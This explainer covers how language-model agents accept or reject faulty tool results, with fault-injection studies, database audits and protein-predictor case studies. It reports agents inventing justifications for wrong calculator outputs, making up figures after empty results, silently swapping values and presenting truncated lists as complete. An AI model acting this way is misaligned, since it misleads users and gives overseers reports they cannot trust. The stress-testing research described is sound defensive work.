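# Language-model agents and faulty tool results: when they accept them, when they should trust them, and how to check them

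## What a tool result is and how it can be wrong

A language-model agent is a computer program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A plain chatbot answers from what its model learned in training, but an agent can also call tools, such as calculators, search engines, databases, simulators or other trained models, and use the results. Programmers use agents to write software, and chemists use them to choose which molecules to make. If a tool returns a wrong result, the error can end up in the agent's answer. But an agent that doubts its tools too readily throws away correct results.

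### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request that ordinary software can carry out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developers' guide from the maker of the Claude models, describes the cycle. The developer's program sends the model the user's question and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a call, which gives the name of a tool and its inputs, for instance a solubility predictor and the structure of a molecule. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either makes another call, which repeats the cycle, or writes its final answer.

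A tool result is the output that the program adds to the conversation. The model can't see the tool's code or the data behind it. In the sample weather exchange in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the entire result is the string "15 degrees". The model would read the same string whether it came from a working weather station, a stale copy of last week's data or a programming bug.

In larger systems, the model may not read every value. *El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Ghazi Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery agent that can take a request such as "predict aqueous solubilities" for 50 molecules. The software runs a separate calculation for each molecule, many of them in parallel, without going back to the language model, and stores the numbers in a database. The model gets a summary of the run and looks up individual records when it needs them. A wrong solubility in such a database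 could remove a molecule from a shortlist even though the model never read the number.

### Specialist predictors and prior knowledge

A calculator gives the right answer when it receives the right sum, so its errors usually come from the input. A specialist predictor is a model trained on measured examples of one narrow property, such as solubility or protein structure. *ADMET-AI*, for example, uses a neural network to estimate how the body would absorb, distribute, break down and excrete a candidate drug, and whether the drug would be toxic. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tools Fail* that a learned tool can be wrong even when its input is perfect. The consequences can be large because some agents rely on their predictors at every step. In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) found that their molecule-designing agent met its goals when the predictors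 were reliable for the chemistry involved and fell short when they were not.

A language model can answer some questions from prior knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Anthropic's guide advises developers to leave tools out where this is enough, as in translation or general-knowledge questions. Solubility is an intermediate case, where the model can make a rough estimate from a compound's name and structure. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for such an estimate, with a list of measured compounds to help. An agent therefore often has two estimates of the same quantity, one from the tool and a rougher one from the model.

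Even a rough estimate can reveal a wrong result. Sun and colleagues give the example of a person multiplying 120 by 131, who expects something around 10,000 that ends in zero. That person would reject 157,203 without working out the true product, 15,720.

### Explicit and silent errors

An explicit error is a fault that the tool result labels as an error. If the weather service is down, the developer's program can return a message saying so, with a marker, `is_error`, set to true. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way for programs to offer tools to language models, calls the same marker `isError`. According to its *Errors* page, the protocol's software kit for developers sets the marker whenever a tool crashes. The page advises developers to put a recovery hint in the message, since the model has nothing else to work with. In the page's example, an agent asks for a note that does not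 exist, and the error message lists the notes that do, so the model can retry with a valid name.

A silent error is a wrong result that a tool returns in the normal format, without crashing or giving an error message. An error marker set to false therefore means only that no code reported a failure, and the content may still be wrong.

Format checks do little to catch wrong results. The Model Context Protocol lets a developer publish an output schema, a formal description of the fields in a result and their types. The weather schema on the protocol's *Tools* (2026) page requires a temperature, a description of conditions and a humidity, which must be a number and is described as a percentage. A humidity of 650 satisfies that schema. A developer could add an upper limit, but would have to think of it first. Such a result is a silent error under the criterion that *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping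 agents, takes from Sun and colleagues, because it satisfies the schema, raises no exception and is wrong.

Silent errors also include results that are accurate but incomplete. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, count a failure as silent when the call appears to succeed, the information falls short of what the task needs, and nothing discloses the shortfall to the agent or the user. In their example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records". A line of text can be enough to make such an error explicit. For example, El Agente Fármaco's database interface indicates when it has cut a result short.

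### Four answers to one solubility question

Suppose an agent asks a predictor how well a solid compound dissolves in water. The compound's molar mass is 300 g/mol, so one mole (the chemist's standard count of molecules) weighs 300 grams. Solubilities vary over many powers of ten, so chemists quote them as logS, the base-10 logarithm of the solubility S in moles per litre. *AqSolDB, a curated reference set of aqueous solubility and 2D descriptors* (Sorkun, Khetan and Er, 2019) uses this scale for 9,982 compounds, classing those at 0 and above as highly soluble and those below −4 as insoluble. For this compound, a logS of 0 means 300 grams per litre, and each drop of 1 in logS divides that by ten.

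S has an upper limit. At a density of about 1.3 g/mL, a litre of the pure solid weighs 1,300 grams, which is 1,300 / 300 ≈ 4.3 moles. A litre of solution cannot hold more of the compound than a litre of the pure solid, so S cannot exceed about 4.3 mol per litre, and logS cannot exceed log₁₀ 4.3 ≈ 0.64. A density of 1.5 g/mL would raise the limit on logS only to 0.70. The limit applies to moles per litre of finished solution, and a value recorded per litre of *added water* can correctly exceed it. For example, about two kilograms of table sugar dissolve in a litre of water, and the syrup takes up far more than a litre.

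Now let the predictor return one of four things.

| Return | What it would mean | Kind of fault | Range check with a ceiling of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message | No value | Explicit error | Not needed |
| logS = +3 | 300 kg per litre | Silent error, impossible value | Rejects it |
| logS = +0.5 | About 950 g per litre | Implausible value, perhaps correct | Lets it through |
| logS = −2, when the truth is −4 | 3 g per litre, against a true 0.03 g | Silent error, plausible wrong value | Lets it through |

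The error message is the easy case. The agent has no number to misuse, and it can try again or look elsewhere.

A logS of +3 is physically impossible for this compound, because it would mean 300 kg in one litre, about thirteen times the density of osmium, the densest element. A range check, a few lines of code that compare a number with fixed limits, catches the error using only the compound's molar mass and rough density. *ADME prediction with KNIME* (Falcón-Cano, Molina and Cabrera-Pérez, 2020) used a cruder limit for all compounds. It cut off its solubility data at +1.7, or about 55 mol per litre, because a compound above that limit would have more moles per litre than pure water. Sorkun's collection had contained values up to +2.1. The general limit also catches the +3, but it would pass a logS of +1.5, which for this compound means 9.5 kg per litre. A ceiling calculated for the specific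 compound would catch that too.

The +0.5 is physically possible but implausible, because it lies far from what chemists usually observe. At that concentration, the compound would fill nearly three quarters of each litre of solution, leaving about a quarter of a litre for the water. Some substances, including sugars, do dissolve this well. A developer could lower the limit to 0 to catch the +0.5, but the check would then also reject correct results for every compound that really is highly soluble. ADMET-AI instead compares each prediction with its predictions for approved drugs, which helps a reader see how unusual a value is but doesn't establish whether it is wrong.

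The −2 is harder to catch because it is a plausible value, though wrong by a factor of a hundred. Sorkun and colleagues class compounds between −2 and −4 as slightly soluble, so the false value and the true one are at opposite ends of the same class. A range check can't help, because any range narrow enough to exclude −2 would also exclude many true solubilities. To catch the error, the agent needs information about this particular compound, such as a laboratory measurement, a second predictor or the model's own estimate from the structure.

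A solubility value can be somewhat off without counting as wrong, because both measurements and predictions vary. Sorkun and colleagues cite an average standard deviation of 0.5 log units, roughly a factor of three, between measurements of the same compound from different sources. Llompart, Minoletti and colleagues (2024), in *Will we ever be able to accurately predict solubility?*, note that the spread between laboratories can reach a full log unit. Falcón-Cano and colleagues put the typical error of published predictors at 0.6 to 0.7. A tool that returns −3.6 when the true value is −4 is therefore about as accurate as can be expected.

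Sun and colleagues count an error as critical when the result differs from the true value by more than some margin ε and this makes the final answer worse, so the tolerance depends on the task. If the user needs a solubility of at least 1 gram per litre, which for this compound is a logS of about −2.5, the false value of −2 changes the answer from "no" to "yes". If the user needs 10 grams per litre, the false value and the true one both lead to "no", and the error does no harm.

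### Two mistakes that pull against each other

The tool can be right or wrong, and the agent can accept its result or reject it.

| | Agent accepts the result | Agent rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Correct use of the tool | Mistake: disregarding a correct result |
| **Tool is wrong** | Mistake: accepting a wrong result | Correct rejection, though the agent still needs an answer |

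Agents often accept wrong results. In one condition of *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), they adopted corrupted search results 68% of the time on average. Rejection is harder to observe because the agent may not mention it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes models that receive a corrupted calculator result and later use a different number, often the correct one, without calling the calculator again or mentioning the error. An agent could also replace a correct result without saying so.

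Both mistakes come from one decision, which the agent has to make without knowing the true value. As an invented example, suppose the model's own estimate of logS has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the tool is either exactly right or 2 units off, as with the −2 above. The agent rejects any tool result that differs from its own estimate by more than some threshold.

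With a threshold of 2, the agent discards about 5% of correct results and accepts half of the wrong ones. This is a fairly strong form of deference, which means taking the tool's answer over one's own. With a threshold of 1, the agent accepts only 16% of wrong results but discards 32% of correct ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts 6% of wrong results and discards 62% of correct ones. In this simple picture, telling the agent to be suspicious of its tools amounts to lowering the threshold.

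How often the tool errs also matters. If the predictor is wrong on one call in twenty, about seven of every eight results rejected by an agent with a threshold of 1 are correct. Real agents do raise false alarms. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, although some of those trials contained genuine error messages.

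Better information reduces both mistakes at once. If the model's own estimate missed by 0.5 instead of 1, a threshold of 1 would discard about 5% of correct results and accept about 2% of wrong ones. A physical ceiling also provides such information, and it is easy to get. If the limit and the molar mass behind it are right, the agent never discards a correct result by rejecting the +3. The −2 has no such limit, so the agent has to weigh one uncertain estimate against another.

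## How scientific tools come to return wrong results

Scientific databases and predictors return errors without warning in ordinary use. Many of these errors arise in the several programs that a result passes through before it reaches the agent.

### From the agent to the database and back

Suppose an agent wants to know how active a gene is in the liver and calls Expression Atlas, a public collection of such measurements. A wrapper, which is code written for agents, translates the call into a request that the database can process. The wrapper sends the request to the database's application programming interface (API), the entry point for other programs, and the answer comes back the same way. The developers of the API and the wrapper decided which fields to pass on. The agent never receives the fields they left out, but the result still arrives in a valid format.

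Singh and colleagues documented such losses in ToolUniverse, a platform whose wrappers connect agents to biological databases and other research tools. Five of their cases show what can be lost.

| What is lost | Tool | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Expression Atlas | A value that could be in TPM or FPKM, two different scales of gene activity |
| Qualifier | ChIP-Atlas, a map of where proteins attach to DNA | Records for the protein SMAD3, with its phosphorylated (chemically modified) form merged in |
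| Missing-data flag | ClinicalTrials.gov | A success status and an empty outcomes field, where the website states that the trial has posted no results |
| Rest of the list | EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy structures | At most 1,000 records per search, from more than 61,000 |
| Software version | InterPro, a classification of proteins | Matches that could come from version 5 or version 6 of the matching program |

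Sometimes the API doesn't return a piece of information, such as the unit in Expression Atlas. In other cases the API returns it but the wrapper drops it. ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants, collects reports from many submitters, and its API marks the ones that count towards a variant's overall classification. The ToolUniverse wrapper omits the mark, so the agent can't tell those reports from the rest. Records can also become inconsistent over time. Expression Atlas lists one experiment as E-MTAB-5214 on its website and E-GTEX-8 in its API, and the wrapper can't match the two.

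The agent can also misread a result that arrives intact. ChIP-Atlas scores how strongly the data support each site as −10 × log₁₀ q, where a smaller q means the site is less likely to be a chance finding. A score of 500 therefore means q = 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent read it as a raw count.

Other errors come from settings that nobody chose. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code for a simulator and called a density model without specifying whether density should change with pressure. By default, the simulator made it change. The agent kept a log of its assumptions but did not record this one, because it had not treated the setting as a choice.

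### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues randomly selected 63 main tools from ToolUniverse. Each main tool is one database or computing resource, and together the 63 had more than 285 wrappers. A language-model agent read each tool's manuals, release notes and bug reports, and listed apparent inconsistencies among the website, API and wrapper. The team turned each suspected failure into a specific request, such as one for the disorder score of every residue in a named protein entry. Another agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, answered the requests through ToolUniverse without being told to look for faults.

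If the first request exposed the failure, the team ran four more, with different inputs where possible. Otherwise, it ran two more. A language model judged the records of these runs. Two authors then checked 198 test cases by hand, covering 15 main tools and 104 wrappers, and the published results are based only on these cases.

Of the 198 cases, 91 (46%) were confirmed as silent failures, in which a call appears to succeed but falls short of the task without any warning. For seven of the 15 tools, more than half of the cases were confirmed, with Expression Atlas highest at 75%.

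Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, or 85% together. The other 14 were limits of the underlying tool, misreadings by the agent and three cases that the auditors could not place. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences, followed by 20 problems with searching, filtering or ranking. Misinterpretation by the agent accounted for only five. In most cases, a more capable language model would therefore have had little information to help it avoid the failure, since the missing field was not in the text it read.

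The agent could still have warned the user that a list might be incomplete. Singh and colleagues observed that it generally reported explicit errors, such as a failed login, but often said nothing about possible truncation. They call this silent amplification, because the agent turns a partial result into a claim about the whole database.

### Requests that a server misreads

A tool can also mishandle a request without reporting an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied commercial data services rather than scientific ones, but the fault could occur in any searchable database. They asked a people-search service for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service returned 28,417 records when they wrote the size range as "51,200", but 160,884 when they wrote it as "51-200", the same number as with no size filter. The server had ignored the filter and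 reported success. When they wrote "vice_president" instead of the service's term, "vp", the server returned zero records, again without an error. A chemistry database that ignored a temperature filter in the same way would return solubilities measured at every temperature.

To find such cases, the researchers compared three calls: one without the filter, one with a valid value and one with a slightly wrong value, such as a synonym. If the wrong value returns the same records as no filter, the server has ignored it. They scored 219 altered requests to 27 vendors. When a machine-readable schema specified a parameter's allowed values or format, none of the 111 faulty requests failed silently. A validation program rejected almost all of them before they reached the vendor. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 faulty requests failed silently. Format checks catch few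 wrong results, as the humidity example showed, but they can stop many bad requests. However, only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions had any rule that a program could check.

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve language models. One filter accepted eighteen terms, but its description gave only one as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the server did not recognise. When the researchers put the full list into the schema, the failures fell to 0 of 89.

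The agent got an empty result in 94 runs. In 41% of these it told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. In eleven runs it tried again with another term, but none of these attempts found any records. The sample is limited because the researchers reached all 27 vendors through a gateway run by Monid, a company they are affiliated with, and tested only endpoints that cost two cents or less per call.

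### Predictors outside their validity domain

Unlike a database, which can return nothing, a specialist predictor usually returns a number for any input it can read. Once trained, it is a fixed formula whose parameters the developers adjusted until its outputs matched measured examples. The formula does not compare a new molecule with those examples, and they constrain its outputs only for similar inputs.

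Suppose a solubility predictor was trained only on uncharged compounds, and its inputs describe size and shape but not charge. Given the sodium salt of an acidic drug, it would return roughly the value for the uncharged drug, say a logS of −4. The salt might be a thousand times more soluble, with a logS of −1. The −4 would be wrong but plausible, and nothing in the output would show that the predictor had never been trained on a salt.

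Developers can add a warning for inputs that lie outside a model's validity domain. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for identifying such inputs. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied it to a predictor of the work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a material. As inputs moved away from the training data, the predictor's errors grew and its error bars became less reliable. Users most need error bars for unfamiliar inputs, but the error bars may be least reliable there because they are also estimates from the model.

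*Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), a review, notes that many machine-learning models in the field have no explicit way to mark where their predictions are reliable. An agent using such a model may not warn that a prediction is unreliable either. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found in tests that a drug-discovery agent seldom recognised when a requested class of molecule was outside its scope, although its answers were consistently clear and relevant in form.

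### Protein structures that are confident and wrong

Protein structure predictors flag possible errors. AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Researchers generally treat scores above 70 as high confidence and above 90 as very high. The score often helps, but the same trained system produces both the score and the structure, and both can be wrong on the same inputs.

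Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *CONFIDE*, call a predicted structure hallucinated when its confidence score, pLDDT, is high but its atoms lie far from their positions in the experimental structure. In one test, on complexes held together by molecular glues (small molecules that make two proteins bind to each other), the correlation between pLDDT and error was 0.42, ignoring the sign, where 1 would mean that pLDDT ranked the structures perfectly by error. Some predicted structures contained clashes, defined as atoms less than 1.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) apart. The correlation between pLDDT and the number of clashes was only 0.18, although a short program could count the clashes by measuring the distances between atoms.

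Gao and colleagues' own score, which adds a measure from the predictor's internal calculations, reached 0.73 on the molecular-glue complexes. They chose its weights by trying every combination of whole numbers from −10 to 10 and reporting the best, so the score would probably do worse on new complexes.

Running the predictor again may not expose the error. In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025), Gopalan and Narayanan, two of the three ToolUniverse auditors, generated fifteen predictions for each of 72 proteins that consist mostly of stretches without a fixed shape. The confidence scores barely changed from run to run, yet the predictions for 22% of the residues (the amino-acid units of a protein) conflicted with experimental records. That 22% combines confident errors, where AlphaFold 3 predicted structure but experiments show disorder, with low-confidence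 predictions where experiments show order.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins to see whether the predictions would change too. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every amino acid in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest one. This removes the main contacts that hold ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar predictors still put ATP in the pocket. The researchers then disrupted the pockets in 285 complexes. Among AlphaFold 3 predictions with confidence above 80, between 42% and 52% kept the bound molecule in its original position, depending on the type of disruption, compared with 78% for intact pockets.

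Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, made deliberately damaging changes throughout 200 proteins. With 20% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3's average ranking score, an overall confidence measure, was still 0.62, above the usual cutoff of 0.6. They compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the unaltered protein, and the true shapes of most of the altered proteins are unknown. They also tested 15 proteins for which earlier experiments had identified the regions where changes make the protein switch to another fold. AlphaFold 3 mostly kept the original fold for these too.

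Even a correct structure may not give the user the information they need. LoPrete and Jeremić (2026, *Confident and Wrong*) designed variants of lanmodulin, a natural protein that binds rare-earth metals, and measured which ones bound terbium. They generated about 10,000 proteins for one set and kept 93, filtering on structure confidence and other criteria. For another set of 100, they used a model trained on binding measurements from about 2,500 proteins.

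The confidence-filtered set scored highest on overall fold and on confidence in general, and 90 of its 93 proteins could be produced in the laboratory. Only 15 of those 90 (16.7%) bound terbium, compared with 80 of 96 (83.3%) in the function-guided set, although the function-guided set had the lowest confidence scores. Within the confidence-filtered set, binders and non-binders had the same average confidence, 0.901.

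The gap between the two sets is large partly because the researchers generated them by different methods, and partly because the function model had learned mostly from lanmodulin variants and so was working inside its validity domain. Comparing designs within a set removes the difference in methods. The general confidence score separated binders from non-binders well within the function-guided set (0.85, where 0.5 is chance) but was close to chance within the other two. An agent that filters designs by confidence would not know in advance whether the score could separate binders from non-binders among its designs.

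### Summaries that hide an odd value

Some systems pass tool results to a separate component that writes the answer. In *SciToolAgent* (2025), this component combines the outputs of several scientific tools into one coherent response and is also meant to check that they do not contradict each other. This check can miss an impossible value from one tool if no other tool estimated the same quantity.

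A summariser could describe the compound with the impossible logS of +3 from the earlier example as "highly soluble", which is the correct label for any value above 0. A range check would reject +3 but cannot test the phrase. Averages hide errors too. If 49 compounds have a logS of −3 and one has +3, the mean is −2.88, which looks ordinary.

Direct measurements of this effect on tool values are lacking, but written reports provide related evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents support. For each conclusion, one agent collected supporting passages and another collected passages that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the mismatch from 1 to 5.

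Across seven systems and four sets of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading, ran from about 23% for GPT Luna 5.6 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Complete misrepresentations, which score 5, were rare. Most of the misleading conclusions had some support but left out the qualifications. An odd tool value is easy to lose in the same way, because it often appears in the raw output as an exception to a tidy pattern.

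### What an audit can measure

The 46% in the ToolUniverse audit is the share of suspected faults that the auditors confirmed, not the share of tool calls that go wrong. They searched for discrepancies first, then wrote requests to expose them. The paper describes the 15 tools both as a random selection and as tools with documented problems to investigate. Singh and colleagues warn against treating the proportions as typical. They tested one agent on a small model, so the audit can't show whether an agent on a stronger model would have treated a list that stopped at exactly 1,000 records as suspect.

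Estimating how often silent errors mislead agents requires three rates: how often real calls reach a faulty part of a tool, how often the agent accepts the faulty result, and how often accepting it changes the conclusion. Suppose these are 5%, 80% and 50%. Then 2% of calls lead to a wrong conclusion, and an investigation with 20 independent calls has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one such call. Audits of tools show that faulty parts exist, but not how often scientists' questions reach them.

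Records of real research runs could supply the missing numbers, but few are public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Li and colleagues point out that simulated tools are a poor substitute, because a simulator builds its replies from the documentation, which doesn't mention that the server will discard a filter. Fault injection can at least measure how often agents accept a wrong result, because the experimenter knows both the true value and the false one.

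## Testing whether an agent accepts a wrong result

In a fault-injection test, an experimenter replaces a tool's correct result with a wrong one and records what the agent does next. Sun and colleagues ran an early version in 2024 with a deliberately broken calculator.

### The broken calculator

The researchers generated 300 calculations, each with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). They gave language models each calculation along with a calculator's output, which was wrong in one of three ways. When the true answer was 25, for example, changing a digit gave 21, inserting a digit gave 205 and flipping the sign gave −25. For comparison, the models also answered without a calculator and with a correct one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

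| Model | No calculator (best prompt) | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Loss against no calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 62.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 | 13.7 points |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 | 47.3 points |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 | 20.6 points |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 6.6 points |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than with no calculator. Sun and colleagues describe the drop as "up to 47%", which matches the result for Command-R, but GPT-3.5 had a larger drop in their full results. The models tended to copy the wrong output and make up a justification for it. All five models are much weaker than those now in use.

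When models were told to reason step by step, a one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. In an easier task, the models only had to accept or reject the output. On a mix of the 300 wrong outputs and 300 correct ones, GPT-4 judged between 91% and 97% correctly, depending on the prompt. Models often rejected wrong outputs that they had failed to correct when they had to give the answer themselves. However, the warnings also led the smaller models to reject many correct outputs.

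Whether a model noticed an error depended more on how different the wrong number looked from the correct one than on the numerical difference between them. For example, if the correct answer is 123, a result of 119 is only 4 away but differs in two digits, while −123 is 246 away but differs by one character. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were an exception with flipped signs, which they spotted especially easily even though a flipped sign changes only one character. All the models rejected far fewer errors when the correct answer was above a million.

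The researchers typed the calculator's supposed output into the prompt instead of having these models call a calculator, and this shortcut matters a great deal.

### The steps of the test

Later tests put the wrong result inside the agent's loop, at the point where a real tool would return its output. The solubility predictor from the first section can illustrate the procedure.

1. Call the tool normally and save the correct result, say a logS of −4.
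2. Change only the part that the answer depends on, here from −4 to −2.
3. Leave the rest alone, including the field names, the units and the absence of an error message.
4. Run the agent on its task, and return the same wrong value if it calls the tool again.
5. Compare the final answer with both the true value and the injected one.
6. Run the same questions without the tool.

If the wrong value is the only difference between two runs, the experimenter can attribute a change in the agent's behaviour to that value. *AgentCheck* (2026) is a workbench that automates this comparison. It runs an agent against its real tools, holds every tool response constant except one, and shows the normal and faulty runs side by side. A developer can then change the agent and repeat the same fault.

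The final answer is also easier to score than the agent's behaviour. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two language models labelled the type of failure in each run. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the same runs rose to 0.91 when the scoring instead compared the answer with the known truth.

Two rates summarise the results. The **adoption rate** is the share of runs in which the agent carries the injected value into its final answer, counting only runs in which that value appeared in a tool result. The **override rate** is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. Suppose the wrong value reaches the agent in 80 runs and ends up in 40 final answers. The adoption rate is 50%. If the model could answer the question without the tool in 50 of those 80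 runs, and the agent gave the wrong value in 15 of the 50, the override rate is 30%. The other 25 adoptions came on questions that the model could not answer alone, so it had little reason to doubt the tool.

The runs without the tool also show whether a faulty tool is worse than none. Taking the tool away changes the prompt as well as the information, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept the agent's instructions and tools the same and had the tool return no evidence. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct search results, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 with passages from the wrong pages. GPT-4o, a stronger but now old model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8. In a small trial with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of school mathematics problems with correct results, 52% with no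 evidence and 14% with faulty results.

An agent's score depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. When Zhang and colleagues misled Qwen2.5-7B early on but let later searches return correct pages, its score recovered to 39.1. An experiment that repeats the wrong value on every call is therefore close to a worst-case test.

### Fourteen models and three tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026) applied this kind of test to 14 models and three tools: a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second language model that the agent can give a task to).

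The search test used 418 factual questions. Agents wrote their own queries and received up to five real search results, in which another language model had rewritten the relevant passages to state a wrong answer. The wrong answers were of three kinds. A *plausible* answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. A *transplanted* answer was the answer to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor. An *invented* answer was a nonexistent person, such as "Teslan Fengrave", or an absurd number, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971.

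In the sub-agent test, the agent had to summarise three documents it never saw, but it could ask for a five-sentence summary of each. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to a correct summary. One corrupted summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, said the Transformer used convolution instead of attention.

The code test had 300 problems with one operation each, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The agent wrote Python code, and the experimenters altered every number in its output before the agent saw it. They replaced each number *o* with

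o′ = s × o × r for an upward error, or o′ = s × o ÷ r for a downward error, where r = 1 + p/100.

Here *p* sets the size of the error, and *s* is +1 to keep the sign or −1 to flip it. For an output of 1,234.5 and *p* = 50, *r* is 1.5, so an upward error gives 1,851.75 and a downward error gives 823. Flipping the sign gives −1,851.75 and −823.

For the plausible errors, the researchers drew *p* between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, so about half of them changed the number by less than 10%, apart from any change of sign. For the large errors, *p* ran from 101 to 10,000, so the result was wrong by a factor of 2 to 101. The factor was fixed for each problem, so running the code again gave the same wrong answer. An agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew. For example, at *p* = 50, with an upward error and no change of sign, printing 1 would have returned 1.5.

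The table gives averages over the 14 models, in per cent.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Override by plausible errors | Adoption of other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 | 12.6 transplanted, 36.9 invented |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 27.3 added false claim |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 24.5 large error |

The override rates are more worrying because they cover only questions where the model had the right answer. The four GPT models in the code test solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own. When the executor returned a plausible wrong number, they gave that number as their answer on 49% to 60% of the problems they could otherwise solve.

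No model resisted wrong results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer, for example, adopted only 4.9% of the plausible errors in code output, but 67.7% of those in search results and 49.9% of those in summaries. A developer who tested it only with a calculator would have misjudged how it handles search results. Models that reasoned at length before answering adopted fewer errors. For the larger of two Qwen models, reasoning cut adoption from 37.9% to 19.2% in the code test and from 75.7% to 57.7% in search.

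Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, so the researchers repeated the search test with four stronger ones on 90 of the questions.

| Model | Adoption (%) | Override (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

These four models did somewhat better than the average of the 14 but still adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time. The sample is too small to rank them. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The code test did not include these four models, and stronger models have appeared since.

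### Longer tasks and two faulty tools

Most real work is more complex than a single question with a single tool, so the researchers also tested longer tasks. On questions that needed several successive searches, three models adopted the wrong value 58.9% of the time. In a reading test, the agent answered a multiple-choice question about a long document using a sub-agent's report that contained a false sentence. Seven models chose the option that sentence supported in 94.7% of runs. The agents had little other information, since they answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a report.

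Adoption was lower on math word problems, averaging 21.5%, although two of the seven models brought the average down with rates of 2% or less. The other five ranged from 17.5% to 36.4%.

The most realistic test combined two tools. The agent had to find a literary fact, look up the matching value in a table, and use it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, six models averaged over 98% accuracy on 54 such tasks. When both tools returned plausible wrong results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and a code executor, and to 19.8% with a search engine and a code executor.

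In the pair with the search engine, agents adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts and 52.7% of the wrong calculations. If they caught or missed each error independently, they would avoid both about 0.374 × 0.473, or 18%, of the time, which is close to the 19.8% the researchers measured. Noticing one bad result doesn't seem to have made the agents much more careful with the other. Under the same assumption of independence, an agent that rejects half of the wrong values it sees would reject all five in a chain of five faulty tools only about 3% of the time.

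### Size, sign and type of error

Larger errors are easier to reject, but the effect depends on the tool. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured it for documents placed in a prompt. They asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, gave each model a document containing the answer, and then altered that answer by degrees. They multiplied doses and records by factors from 0.1 to 10, and replaced names with a real one ("Rob Greene" for Bob Green), a fictitious one or an absurd one ("Blob Lawnface").

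Models used the altered answer less often when it was further from their own answer and when they were more confident in their own. For some subjects, when the probability a model assigned to its own answer was ten percentage points higher, it used the document's answer about 4.5 points less often. Even so, when the document was wrong and the model alone would have been right, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time, and the 2024 version of Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time.

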